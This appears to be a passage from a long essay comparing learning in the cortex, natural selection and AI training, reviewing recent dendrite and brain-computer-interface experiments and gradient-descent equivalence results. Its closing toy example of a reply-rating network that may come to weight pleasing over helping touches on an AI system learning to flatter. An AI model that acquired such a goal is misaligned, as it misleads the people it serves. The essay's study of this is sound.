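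Reasoning models differ most from evolved animals in how the inner learner begins. A newborn doesn't inherit its parents' memories, and its own reward circuits shape its values over many years. A chain of reasoning starts from weights that already contain what the model learned from human text. It has no separate innate reward system, and what it learns disappears when the context ends unless the system saves notes or developers train on the chain. Evolution is a better comparison for reasoning models than for early chatbots because reasoning models have a fast inner process shaped by a slower outer one, but that inner process doesn't yet form lasting values from scratch.

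An AI that kept changing its weights after release, in response to its own reward signal, would be much more like a brain that learns throughout life. The cortex's learning rule would then be more useful for understanding how that AI might change while in use than for understanding its original training run.

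## What recordings from living brains show

Yudkowsky and Pope both hold that the brain does not learn by gradient descent. Experimenters can test part of that claim by checking whether a neuron in a living cortex receives its own error signal or only the reward signal that its neighbours also receive. Feedback alignment, predictive coding, the dendritic models and prospective configuration differ in many other ways, but they all require neuron-specific error signals.

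The test is hard because the experimenter has to know whether more activity in a particular neuron would have improved the animal's behaviour, and nobody knows this for an ordinary skill. The neuroscientist Valerio Francioni gave MIT's news service the example of learning the piano. He could record a learner's brain and watch it change with practice, but he wouldn't know how to alter the activity of single neurons to make the learner play better.

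### Neurons whose effect the experimenters chose

Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, got round the problem by deciding for themselves what each neuron did. They posted a preprint in January 2025, and *Nature* published the study in February 2026, as MIT reported. In the preprint, six mice learned to control a striped pattern on a screen through eight or ten neurons in layer 5 of the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain. A random number generator split these neurons into two equal groups, P+ and P−, which lay mixed together in the same patch of tissue. The pattern's angle depended on

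(average activity of P+) − (average activity of P−)

A mouse that turned the pattern to the target angle within 28 seconds got a drop of sugar water. Each group had five neurons, so one extra unit of activity in a P+ neuron raised the difference by 0.2, and one in a P− neuron lowered it by the same amount. The experimenters therefore knew in advance which way each neuron's activity should change.

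The researchers set the target so that a mouse's ordinary activity would reach it about half the time. The mice succeeded on 63% of trials over the first eight days and 80% over the next six. The P− neurons became less active, while the P+ neurons maintained their activity.

This change in firing doesn't show that the neurons had separate teaching signals. A neuron could get the same result from a broadcast reward if it compared the reward with its own random fluctuations:

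change in weight = (learning rate) × (reward − average reward) × (the neuron's fluctuation) × (activity of the sending neuron)

If a fluctuation of size *n* changes the reward by *s* × *n*, where *s* is positive for a P+ neuron and negative for a P− neuron, the update is proportional to *s* × *n*². Since *n*² is never negative, the average update has the same sign as *s*, and the two groups diverge even though every neuron received the same reward signal. So Francioni and colleagues looked at signals in the neurons' dendrites as well as their firing.

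They used a protein that glows when calcium enters a cell, and imaged each neuron at two places, close to the cell body and far up the dendrite that leads to the apical tuft. The two places nearly always lit up together, but not always by matching amounts. For each neuron, the team fitted a line relating the two amounts, then measured each event's residual, its distance above or below the line. If a cell-body event of size 10 usually comes with a dendritic event of size 8, a dendritic event of size 9 has a residual of +1. A positive residual suggests extra input at the dendritic end.

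In about a fifth of the recordings, the activity of surrounding neurons over the previous two seconds predicted whether an event would be above or below the line with 61% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The residuals of all the neurons together predicted whether a trial would succeed, but with only 57% accuracy.

The main test compared periods when the pattern was approaching the target with periods when it was moving away. If all the dendrites received the same error signal, both groups' residuals would shift in the same direction between these periods. They shifted in opposite directions (the values are in standard deviations):

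| | Error falling | Error rising |
|---|---|---|
| P+ dendrites | 0.005 | −0.10 |
| P− dendrites | −0.14 | 0.05 |

The opposite shifts appeared in all six mice, and they remained when the team considered only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both kinds of period.

### What the opposite signals rule out

A single broadcast signal cannot by itself produce this table, because it would amplify or weaken both groups together. Broadcast signals such as dopamine may still contribute to learning. Mark Harnett, who led the research, told MIT that reinforcement through such chemicals works but is inefficient, since all the neurons "basically get only one signal". The preprint claims the first biological evidence of a neuron-specific teaching signal in the brain. That seems too broad, because *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning*, a 2019 review, describes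 a much older candidate in the cerebellum. Harnett told MIT only that this is the first such evidence in the cortex.

The differences between the groups are small, about 0.15 standard deviations, and the evidence for them is weaker than the statistical tests suggest. With six mice and at most five neurons per group in each, there can be at most 30 neurons of each kind, but the tests use sample sizes of 292 for P+ and 240 for P−. The same neurons must have been counted again on different days, and those recordings aren't independent. The agreement across mice is better evidence, since all six would show a difference in this direction only once in 64 times if the direction were random.

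The experiment doesn't show whether the signal is a gradient. All the P+ neurons had the same effect on the pattern, so the experiment could test only the sign of each neuron's signal. An interface that gave one neuron five times the influence of another could show whether their signals also differ in size, as gradients would.

The signals also followed the change in the error rather than its size. Suppose the pattern is stuck 60° from the target. Backpropagation would give the P+ neurons a strong signal to increase their activity because the error is large, but a signal that follows the change in the error would be zero. If the pattern then moves to 45° from the target, the error is still large but falling, and the signals in the P+ dendrites are relatively amplified. Francioni and colleagues think their data could also fit target propagation, in which a neuron receives a desired activity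 instead of an error.

The experiment cannot show whether errors pass through several layers. The recorded neurons moved the pattern directly, whereas working out the effect of most neurons in the cortex would require following a chain of connecting weights. The team leaves open whether each level of the cortex computes its own errors or receives them from the level above.

It also leaves open where the signals come from. They might arrive from higher cortical areas, from chemicals such as dopamine, or from the local circuit. The local circuit is worth considering because some of the neurons that had no effect on the pattern showed the same opposite signals, depending on whether their activity correlated with that of the P+ or the P− neurons. Neurons that fire together often excite one another. When the error is falling, the P+ neurons and those correlated with them tend to be active, so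 their dendrites might receive more input because the neurons that excite them are active too. Each neuron would then get an appropriate signal without any circuit computing what that neuron contributed.

To test whether learning needs the signals, the team used light to switch on inhibitory neurons in the cortex's outermost layer, which suppress the dendrites of the cells below. The opposite signals disappeared, and success rates stayed near chance, at 51% in the first eight days and 56% afterwards. But the light also cut the rate of events near the cell bodies by nearly 80%. The team recalibrated the target to keep the chance of reward fair, but the mice still had far fewer events to learn from. The light was also on throughout the task, so it might have impaired performance as much as learning. A cleaner test would remove the dendritic signal only after each attempt and leave the neurons'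 firing alone.

### When a mouse corrects its own mistake

Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata associated with action*, studied a more natural kind of learning. Mice heard a tone and then licked either a left or a right spout. Once the mice were expert, the experimenters moved both spouts to the right, so the left spout stood in the tongue's old path to the right one. On trials where the mouse should have licked right, the share in which it aimed right but touched the left spout rose from 6% to 42%.

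After 54% of these errors, the mouse licked again towards the correct spout. After the rest, it gave up or licked the wrong way. Scheib and colleagues imaged the tufts and the cell bodies of layer 5 neurons in the premotor cortex, on alternate days. They measured how closely each set's activity resembled the pattern that marked a corrected error:

| | Corrected errors | Abandoned errors |
|---|---|---|
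| Tuft dendrites | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| Cell bodies | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The tufts were active mainly when the mouse followed its miss with the right movement. A signal of the miss alone should have been about equally strong on both kinds of trial, because the first lick missed in the same way on both. The activity peaked about 200 milliseconds after the second lick made contact, too late to have caused that lick. This timing fits poorly with deep feedback control, in which the same signal corrects the output and teaches the synapses. It would fit a rule that stores a successful correction after it has happened.

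Scheib and colleagues did not interfere with the tuft signals, and they leave open whether the signals guide learning. Because they imaged tufts and cell bodies on different days, they couldn't compare the two in a single neuron, and they couldn't tell what each neuron contributed to the lick. Gable, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Tuft Dendrite Spikes Are Accompanied by Selective Input From Distinct Functional Networks*, found that in the same kind of neuron, the synaptic activity around a tuft spike lasts hundreds of milliseconds and is highly specific to the dendrite that spikes. The wiring could therefore deliver different signals to different neurons, but this doesn't show what the signals mean.

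### Looking for gradients in the human brain

*Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues, 2026) looks for backpropagation on a much larger scale, because nobody can image single dendrites in a healthy person's brain. It uses two existing sets of recordings. In the first, eight people each viewed 10,000 photographs during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which follows blood flow and shows where activity occurs. In the second, four people viewed 22,500 images during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up magnetic fields outside the head and shows when activity occurs.

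They then showed photographs to DINOv3, an image network that learns without labels by training one copy of itself to match another, slowly changing copy. For each photograph, they recorded the activities and computed the gradients in 12 layers. They fitted a linear formula to predict the brain's responses from each layer's activities or gradients, and tested it on photographs they had held back.

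They reasoned that if the brain does something like backpropagation, the gradients should predict its responses, but later than the activities do. The activities should match the brain in order from the first visual areas upwards, and the gradients should then match it from the top back down.

The gradients did predict the responses, in DINOv3 and in seven other image networks. They also improved on predictions from the activities alone, mostly in higher visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the image appeared. But the order was wrong:

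| | Activities | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between an area's distance from the first visual area and the depth of its best-matching layer | 0.35 | −0.27 |
| Timing of the best match | Early layers first, late layers afterwards | All layers together, at the same time as the last layer's activities |

In backpropagation, each layer receives its own gradient, so if the brain learned this way, the gradients of early layers should best match the first visual areas. But Raugel and colleagues found that the gradients of late layers matched those areas best. They conclude that networks and brains probably learn similar representations by fundamentally different mechanisms.

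### Whether a scan could detect a learning signal

That conclusion is stronger than the measurements allow. The mouse experiment suggests one reason. When error was rising, the P+ residuals were about 0.11 lower than when it was falling, and the P− residuals were 0.19 higher. The two groups of neurons were intermingled, so an instrument that averaged over both would have measured a rise of only 0.04. A location in an fMRI image contains a vast number of neurons, and if each has an error signal of its own, many of those signals will cancel.

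A gradient also depends on the target. If the bear had heard the river but smelled no salmon, its network would have had a different gradient, even though its activity on first seeing the river would have been the same. DINOv3's target comes from a second copy of the network, and nobody knows what target, if any, a person's visual cortex has when the person looks at a photograph. A brain could therefore run backpropagation exactly and still produce gradients unlike DINOv3's.

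The timing result is also hard to interpret because different layers can have similar gradients. Once a network's activities are given, each layer's error is a weighted sum of the errors in the layer above. In a chain of units with weights of 1, an output error of −1 produces an error of −1 at every layer, so every layer's gradient signal carries the same information and would match the brain at the same moment. DINOv3 is far more complicated, but its gradients may still share enough information across layers to blur the order. The team also sampled the MEG signal once every 33 milliseconds, which is longer than a signal takes to pass from one neuron to the next. That was still often enough to reveal the order of the forward activities.

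The positive finding is ambiguous for similar reasons. A gradient is computed from the photograph, and it tends to be large for photographs the network handles badly. Higher visual areas might respond to such photographs because they are unusual or hold attention. The gradient would then predict brain activity even if the brain were not learning.

Raugel and colleagues acknowledge that neither method can separate the layers of the cortex or detect changes at synapses, and they suggest invasive recordings in animals. It would also help to run the same analysis on a simulated brain known to use backpropagation, after blurring its activity as a scanner would. If the analysis didn't recover the right order there, its failure to find that order in people would mean little. For now, the study is mainly evidence against the idea that a separate wave of error signals, large enough to detect from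 outside the head, descends through the visual areas after each image.

### Different rules at different synapses

Recordings can also show what makes a synapse change. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) followed individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice as they learned a task. According to PsyPost, the mice learned to press a lever at the sound of a tone to get water. The synapses were on pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3, near the surface of the cortex. Synapses on basal dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired, while those on apical dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active together with nearby synapses. When the team blocked the neurons' firing, basal synapses strengthened less, but apical ones were unaffected.

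The apical result is a problem for the Kolen-Pollack rule and the weight mirror, in which changes to return synapses depend on the activity of both neurons they join. If return connections end on apical dendrites, blocking the receiving neuron's firing should have disrupted learning at those synapses. The experiment isn't conclusive, because not every input to an apical dendrite is feedback, and layer 5 neurons may follow other rules.

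The basal result fits the simple Hebbian formula, but also several rules that use errors. In Galloni and colleagues' model, feedback changes how much a neuron fires, so a synapse whose changes depend on firing would respond to the error indirectly. To tell the Hebbian and error-based rules apart, an experimenter would need to know what error each neuron should have received, as in the interface experiment, while also watching its synapses.

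Learning doesn't always show up in the basal dendrites, where most of the dendritic models place it. In *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022) taught mice to fear a sound. Afterward, neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the auditory cortex had stronger responses to the sound in their tufts, but not in their basal dendrites. The neurons' output also rose. At least for this kind of learning, the tuft seems to store part of what the animal learned.

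The most striking case of a dendritic event that changes synapses comes from the hippocampus, a structure beneath the cortex that is important for memory and navigation. Bittner, Milstein and colleagues reported in 2017 that some neurons there acquire a place field in a single trial, meaning they start firing whenever the mouse returns to a certain spot. The dendritic event, a plateau potential, strengthens inputs that were active up to several seconds before or after it, including inputs that did not help make the neuron fire. Hebb's rule could not produce this change. The team called the process behavioural-timescale plasticity because the window is as long as an animal's actions.

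A window of seconds would give late feedback time to arrive and is long enough for Bacvanski and colleagues' model. A plateau also occurs in one neuron at a time, as a neuron-specific teaching signal would. But a mouse exploring a track makes no obvious mistake, and the plateau may mark a place as worth remembering rather than signal an error. If plateaus do signal errors, they should be more frequent in neurons whose extra activity would help the animal. Francioni and colleagues note that mice can learn to control an interface with hippocampal neurons, so their method could test this.

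### Telling learning rules apart by changing the decoder

Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022), in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, designed a test that needs only recordings of neurons' firing. Monkeys can learn to move a cursor with activity in their motor cortex, which a decoder converts into a position using a set of weights. If experimenters suddenly change the decoder, the monkey has to relearn the task.

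Changing the decoder helps distinguish two kinds of learner. A supervised learner sends the cursor's error back to the neurons using an internal estimate of how each neuron affects the cursor, and just after the change this estimate is out of date. A learner that uses broadcast reward and fluctuations in its own activity has no such estimate, so on average it follows the true gradient for the new decoder.

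Take two neurons, A and B. Under the old decoder only A moved the cursor, and under the new one

cursor height = 0.6 × A + 0.8 × B

If the cursor is too low, the supervised learner still raises A alone. This raises the cursor, so learning continues, but more slowly. The reward learner raises A and B in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8. These two directions differ by 53°, so an experimenter could distinguish the learners by watching which neurons change.

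Because real activity unfolds over time, Portes and colleagues looked at how the neurons' activity at one moment leads to their activity at the next. They worked out how each rule should change this relationship and measured which prediction the actual change resembled more. In simulated networks, the method identified the learning rule that had trained the network, but they have not tried it on an animal.

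The prediction for reward learning assumes that all the neurons fluctuate equally. If A's fluctuations had twice the variance of B's, the ratio of A's updates to B's would double, and the average direction would be 19° from the gradient. An experimenter would have to measure the fluctuations and correct for them, which the method allows. A supervised learner might also update its internal estimate as it practised with the new decoder. It would then follow the gradient and look like a reward learner, so the clearest evidence should come soon after the change. The test separates learners that have an outdated estimate from learners that follow the gradient on average, but a brain could follow the gradient on average with or without neuron-specific error signals. Francioni and colleagues' dendritic measurements would resolve that ambiguity.

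### What would count against each account

The interface experiment is particularly hard to explain with feedback alignment that uses fixed random connections. A formula in a computer set the connection from neurons to pattern, so that connection couldn't adapt to the feedback as the method requires. Random feedback would have given the wrong sign to about half the neurons in each group, so the two groups would have looked alike on average. Either the feedback connections learned how each neuron affected the pattern, or the signals came from local connections between neurons that fire together.

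| Account | Result that would count against it | Recordings so far |
|---|---|---|
| One reward signal for all neurons | Opposite signals in neurons with opposite effects | Francioni and colleagues found them in one cortical area |
| Fixed random feedback | Signals that suit each neuron's effect when the output connections cannot adapt | The same experiment counts against it, unless the signals are local |
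| Return connections that learn from the firing of both neurons | Return synapses that strengthen when the receiving neuron cannot fire | Wright and colleagues saw this in apical synapses, though perhaps not in return connections |
| Separate error neurons | A thorough search that finds no neurons whose firing tracks the error | O'Reilly finds no significant evidence of separate populations |
| Errors in dendrites | Normal learning after the dendritic signals disappear | Learning failed, but so did most of the neurons' firing |
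| Errors as changes in firing over time (O'Reilly) | Normal learning without the bursts that bring the outcome to the thalamus | No direct test; dendritic signals differed even where firing did not |
| Feedback that drives the output to its target | Teaching signals that begin only after the correction | Scheib and colleagues saw late tuft signals, but don't know if they teach |
| Settling before synapses change | Synapses that follow the gradient where settling predicts something else | Only fits to behavioural data and signs of quick activity changes after rewards |

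Testing the last row requires an experiment in which the two methods predict different results, and adding a second readout to the interface would provide one. Two groups of neurons would share some of their inputs, and each group would control its own pattern. The experimenters would keep the second pattern on target, where the mouse can see it, and move the target of the first. Under backpropagation, the second group has no error. If the brain settles first, the second group should show a compensating error in the opposite direction, half as large as the first group's if the circuit resembles the bear's network. The groups in the mouse experiment differed by only about 0.15 standard deviations, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as much data.

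## Whether following a gradient separates learning from evolution

Biologists have described natural selection as movement along a gradient since the 1970s, and under some conditions random mutation of a network's weights also amounts to gradient descent. Yet discussions of AI risk often treat gradients as what separates learning from evolution. On this view, a brain or a network may follow a gradient, while natural selection only tries variants and keeps what survives. Finding something like gradient descent in the cortex would then group human learning with AI training and separate both from evolution.

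### Selection as climbing a gradient

Quantitative genetics is the study of traits that many genes affect. Its standard equation for evolutionary change, which Russell Lande published in 1979, is

change in mean traits = (table of genetic covariances) × (selection gradient)

The selection gradient has one number per trait, which is how fast the logarithm of the population's mean fitness rises as that trait's mean rises and the other traits' means stay fixed. The table shows how much heritable variation each trait has and how far traits vary together because the same genes affect them.

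Suppose deeper beaks help a bird survive, with a selection gradient of 0.2, and beak length makes no difference. Depth and length each have a heritable variance of 0.5, and their heritable covariance is 0.25. In one generation, mean depth rises by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and mean length rises by 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 because it covaries with depth. This change increases fitness, but its direction is 27° away from that of steepest increase. A trait without heritable variation doesn't change, however strong the selection on it. Pope makes this point about caring for genetic fitness, which could not spread among people who didn't vary in it.

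The equation assumes that heritable values follow a bell curve and that an animal's fitness doesn't depend on which other types are around. When fitness does depend on them, selection can lower average fitness, as it did with the hens that laid more eggs by bullying their neighbours.

### Mutating a network's weights

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a related result for neural networks. Their procedure needs only one network and no population:

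1. Add a small random number to every weight at once.
2. If the loss has not risen, keep the mutation.
3. If the loss has risen, keep the mutation with a probability that falls as the rise gets larger. A setting, here called the strictness, determines how quickly it falls. Otherwise restore the old weights.

When the mutations are very small, each weight moves on average by

average change = − ½ × strictness × (mutation size)² × (slope of the loss for that weight)

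which is the gradient descent formula with a learning rate of ½ × strictness × (mutation size)². On top of this average comes random scatter. For a single weight with a slope of 2, a mutation size of 0.001 and a strictness of 100, the average change is 0.0001 per step and the scatter is 0.001, ten times larger. Scatter grows more slowly than steady movement, so after 100 steps both are about 0.01. After 2,500 steps with the same slope the weight has moved 0.25, give or take 0.05. If the procedure rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the average change still points down the gradient, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

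Whitelam and colleagues checked this on networks that learned to reproduce a sine wave. With 90 weights, single runs wandered around the path that gradient descent took, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely. The same was true of a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights, for which they averaged 100 runs. But when the procedure sometimes accepted harmful mutations, as natural populations do, single runs looked little like gradient descent and only the average matched it. With larger mutations, the networks could still learn but no longer followed the gradient. The proof also does not cover schemes in which networks exchange weights or change their wiring.

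### The dispute over the equivalence

Natural selection is a good deal messier than this procedure. *Genes did misalignment first*, an essay that looks to evolution for lessons about AI, relies on conditions that Oly Sourbut worked out for selection itself. In Sourbut's simplest model, a parent leaves a perfect clone and a mutant, and the fitter of the two is more likely to found the next generation. As the mutations shrink, the expected step points exactly along the gradient of fitness. Sourbut grants that no condition wholly holds in nature:

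| Condition | In nature | Effect on the match |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness depends only on the genome | Rivals, predators and climate change what is fit | Selection climbs locally, but the hill keeps moving |
| The genome is a fixed list of continuous numbers | DNA has four letters, and genomes gain and lose stretches | The slope becomes an approximation |
| Mutations are equally likely in every direction | Some kinds are much more common | The average step leans towards the common kinds |
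| Mutations are infinitesimal | One mutation can disable a gene | The step reflects more than the local slope |
| One lineage at a time, without mixing | Many mutations spread at once, and sex shuffles them | A second version of the proof allows this, if mixing is complete and no species split |

Critics on LessWrong, the forum where Sourbut posted the proof, objected to the word "equivalent", partly because the noise in training differs from random mutation. Engineers estimate the gradient from a small batch of examples, so the noise has a structure that comes from the data. Suppose two weights have slopes of +1 and +1 on half of the batches and −1 and −1 on the rest. The average slope is zero, but each training step pushes both weights up or both down. Random mutations push them in opposite directions half the time. Sourbut conceded that the proof doesn't match the noise in training. The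 critics also pointed out that the size of an evolutionary step depends on the gradient in a way that plain gradient descent doesn't. Sourbut replied that engineers' refinements to gradient descent alter the step size too.

These details would matter to someone predicting which network a training run will produce. The most damaging objection is that the average step had to follow the gradient. If mutations are equally likely in every direction, only the fitness function distinguishes one direction from another. By that standard, nearly every local search is gradient descent. The equivalence holds in its limit, but it is therefore weak evidence that evolution and AI training resemble each other. It also doesn't cover the step from genome to mind, on which Pope rests much of his case in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

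### Any rule that works follows a gradient

The neuroscientists Blake Richards and Konrad Kording made the same observation about brains in 2023. Any system that improves through small changes, they argued, must make changes that correlate with the gradient of its performance, so physiologists who look for useful plasticity have been looking for gradient estimates all along. Raman and O’Leary (2021), in *Frozen algorithms*, give the reasoning. For a small set of synaptic changes,

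change in error ≈ (sum over synapses of slope × change) + (a term for curvature)

In a partly trained network, most random changes do harm, so the curvature term is positive on average for such changes. The error can then fall only if the first term is negative, which means the change must be less than 90° from the gradient step, as Galloni and colleagues pointed out.

Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, went further. They proved that if a learning rule makes continuous or small enough changes and improves some measure of performance, its updates can always be written as

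change in weights = (table) × (downhill gradient)

where the table stretches some directions more than others but never turns a direction by 90° or more. Performance may even get worse for a while, provided that it improves over a longer window. Lande's equation has this form too, with the genetic covariances as the table, as long as every combination of traits has some heritable variation.

By itself, the claim that the brain follows a gradient says little more than that it improves with practice. Evidence from models is limited in a similar way. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* reports that gradient descent predicted how neurons in a visual area of monkeys changed after object training. The paper adds that this may not be surprising, because gradient descent is the optimal way for a distributed system to adapt to a task. The fit is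 evidence that the monkeys' cortex changed efficiently, but it doesn't show what mechanism produced the change.

The claim regains its content once somebody specifies how close the match is. Shoji and colleagues measure this by how unevenly the table has to stretch space. At best, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest is

(1 + sin of the angle) ÷ (1 − sin of the angle)

For the bear's update after settling, 23° from backpropagation's, the ratio is 2.3. At 85° it is about 525.

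The angle also determines how much a learner can gain from each update. *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change* gives the most useful size for a set of synaptic changes as

best size = (cosine of the angle) × (steepness) ÷ (upward curvature)

If the curvature is the same, a learner whose updates have half the cosine with the direction of steepest descent should take steps half as long, and each unit of length lowers the error half as much. The best possible gain per update is therefore a quarter as large.

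### What a single score reveals

Imagine a learner that changes all its weights at random, looks at one overall score, and reverses the change if the score got worse. To find the typical cosine, take a random arrow of length 1 in a space with *N* dimensions. The squares of its *N* components add up to 1, so each square averages 1/*N*. Directions are interchangeable, so the component along the gradient is like any other, and its typical size is

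cosine ≈ 1 ÷ √*N*

If a change to a network's N weights is random, the cosine of the angle between that change and the gradient is typically about 1/√N in size. (Raman and O'Leary's exact average is about 0.80 times this.) For a million weights, the cosine is 0.001 and the angle is 89.94°. For the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the cosine is 0.0000001 and the angle is about six millionths of a degree short of a right angle. Almost all of each random change would be irrelevant to the task.

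More trials improve the estimate. Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, derive the approximate result of averaging *k* random perturbations of *n* numbers, each weighted by its effect:

(cosine)² ≈ *k* ÷ (*k* + *n* + 1)

Matching the bear's 23° takes about 5.4 trials for every number the learner adjusts. A learner with a million weights would need 5.4 million trials for one good update. A brain would need 540 trillion for its synapses. If trials ran at the two per second that Pope assumed for updates, that would take about 8.6 million years.

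Perturbing neurons instead of synapses is faster. The sending neuron's activity is already available at each synapse, so the learner only has to estimate one number per neuron. With about 100 billion neurons, the wait falls to about 8,600 years. Some animals may nonetheless learn this way in smaller circuits. Raman and O'Leary note that a neuron-perturbation model of how songbirds learn to sing led to predictions about the birds' wiring that anatomists later confirmed.

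### Noise as a teacher of feedback connections

The number of trials needed per error falls much further if a brain uses its noise to learn return connections and keeps them. It can then spread the trials over many experiences and send each new error back through the existing connections. The weight mirror works this way, and Kang and colleagues tried to make it more efficient.

Their starting point is that neurons in a layer don't vary independently. Recordings show activity confined to relatively few combinations of neurons, which neuroscientists call the neural manifold. The later layers of a network have learned only from activity of that kind, so most of the useful gradient should lie there as well. Kang and colleagues therefore inject noise only along those combinations. If there are *d* of them, and they contain a fraction *f* of the squared length of the gradient, the formula becomes

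(cosine)² ≈ *f* × *k* ÷ (*k* + *d* + 1)

With 10,000 neurons, 100 combinations and a fraction of 0.8, unrestricted noise gives a cosine of about 0.10 after 100 perturbations, and restricted noise gives about 0.63. The cosine for restricted noise can never exceed √0.8, or about 0.89, so unrestricted noise would overtake it after about 40,000 perturbations.

When Kang and colleagues widened their test networks over a hundredfold range, the number of combinations grew only slowly. Restricted noise worked better than ordinary noise on CIFAR-10 and, in the older image network AlexNet, on ImageNet, though on ImageNet it still did worse than backpropagation. The ImageNet version sent errors back layer by layer, because sending them directly from the output was unstable or did much worse. The output layer always learned from exact gradients. In the ImageNet networks, ordinary noise sometimes gave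 the better angle but worse learning, so the angle is an incomplete measure. Kang and colleagues suggest that step size explains the advantage of restricted noise in the smaller networks. Restricted noise produced larger movements along the true gradient, and raising the learning rate for ordinary noise often made training unstable.

Ikemoto (2026), in *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks*, needs no special noise at all, because its units only fire when noise is present. If a connection has a weight of 0.5, then whenever the sending unit's output fluctuates upwards by 1, the receiving unit's input rises by 0.5 on average. Dividing the covariance of the two by the variance of the sender recovers the weight:

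estimated weight = covariance (sender's output, receiver's input) ÷ variance (sender's output)

The network sends errors back through these estimates. Its updates closely matched backpropagation's on simple regression tasks, and its accuracy was within two percentage points of backpropagation's on a subset of the MNIST digits with up to four hidden layers. Both tests are small. But assuming that each trial provides only a single score can be too pessimistic, because with this method every connected pair of neurons provides its own measurement on every trial.

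### Where the cortex might fall

| Method | What each trial supplies | Cosine after one trial: 1 million weights, 1,000 neurons | Cosine after one trial: 100 trillion synapses, 100 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change all weights at random | One score | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
| Perturb all neurons | One score | 0.03 | 0.000003 |
| Send back approximate errors | A number for each neuron | Depends on the feedback | Depends on the feedback |
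| Backpropagation | The exact slope for each weight | 1 | 1 |

The cosine for the methods in the third row does not have to shrink as the network grows. Raman and O'Leary show that a rule with a poor but constant match to the gradient can learn faster and better when a circuit gains apparently redundant neurons, whereas a single score becomes less useful with each neuron added.

Even very crude error signals do well by comparison. Consider the case where the signal indicates only whether each neuron should be more or less active, not by how much. If the slopes follow a bell curve and every sign is right, the cosine is about 0.80, or 37°, for a network of any size. If only 55% of the signs are right, the cosine falls to 0.80 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.08, which is still some 25,000 times higher than from perturbing all the neurons of a human brain once.

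The signals that Francioni and colleagues found in mice were roughly of this kind. If they do guide learning, that part of the cortex belongs in the third row. But the experiment gives no angle for the whole network, and the 23° in the bear example comes from a toy model with three weights.

Some feedback signals fall between a single score for the whole brain and a separate number for each neuron. In the fruit fly's mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, Raman and O'Leary describe 15 compartments, each with its own types of dopamine neuron. The fly learns to approach a smell that predicts either fructose or aspartic acid, but it needs different groups of these neurons to learn each association. If the compartments were equal in size and controlled separate parts of behaviour, a perturbation rule would have only a fifteenth of the synapses to adjust in each, and the cosine between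 its updates and the gradient would be √15, or about four, times higher.

### Differences that remain

Both the brain and natural selection climb gradients in the weak sense, so the difference in how much information they use is one of degree. Training a network by mutation would yield far less information per trial than backpropagation does, but more trials could make up for it.

That comparison depends on how many things are being adjusted, which partly favours evolution. Each member of a population is a separate trial, so 10,000 animals that differed at 100,000 places in the genome could give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is up to about 0.30. Luck in survival would lower this a lot, but selection need not be a hopeless estimator for a genome. If the same 10,000 lives had to set 100 trillion synapses one by one, the cosine would be 0.00001. Selection could instead build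 a mechanism that sets the synapses. IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, describes simulations in which gradient-like learning evolved under simple dynamics that never computed a gradient. A crude search over a small genome can thus produce a much better estimator for a large brain, so how well selection estimates a gradient has little bearing on how well the brain does.

The remaining difference is the function whose gradient each process follows. For selection it is fitness, for AI training it is a loss that developers wrote down, and for the cortex nobody has identified it. A small angle between the cortex's updates and some gradient won't be enough for critics of the evolution argument to group brains with AI, because two systems can each follow a gradient perfectly and still improve at different things.

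Measuring synapses may not identify the objective either. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* points out that any set of weights that minimises one objective also minimises infinitely many others, and that some pairs of objectives are provably impossible to tell apart. For example, synapses that seem to be balancing excitation against inhibition may do so only as a by-product of predicting sensory input. Francioni and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the mice's objective themselves. For a mouse or a child learning anything else, a neuroscientist would have to assume an objective before measuring how closely the cortex follows that objective's gradient.

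## Whether the learning rule changes what is learned

Two learners with the same objective can turn out differently. Training data never cover every situation, so many settings of the weights usually fit the data equally well, and the learning rule influences which one a learner reaches. The dispute over AI is about what trained systems come to pursue, so how the cortex assigns credit matters to that dispute only if the learning rule also influences goals.

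### Two solutions that fit equally well

In the network that rated replies, "this helps" had an activity of 1, "this pleases" had an activity of 2, and the right rating was always 1. Any pair of weights therefore fits the training examples perfectly if

(weight on helping) + 2 × (weight on pleasing) = 1

Weights of 1 and 0 satisfy this, as do 0 and 0.5 and infinitely many pairs between them. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to reach one of these solutions rather than another.

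Ordinary gradient descent adds to each weight an amount proportional to its slope. Exponentiated-gradient learning multiplies each weight instead:

new weight = old weight × exp(−learning rate × slope)

For small steps, each weight changes by about −(learning rate) × (old weight) × (slope), so strong connections change more than weak ones. A weight can shrink towards zero but never cross it. This fits the brain, where an excitatory synapse does not turn into an inhibitory one.

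Suppose both weights start at 0.01. Under gradient descent, the weight on pleasing gains twice as much as the weight on helping. Under the exponentiated rule, its logarithm gains twice as much, so when the weight on helping has grown by a factor *k*, the weight on pleasing has grown by *k*². Training stops when 0.01*k* + 0.02*k*² = 1, so *k* is about 6.8.

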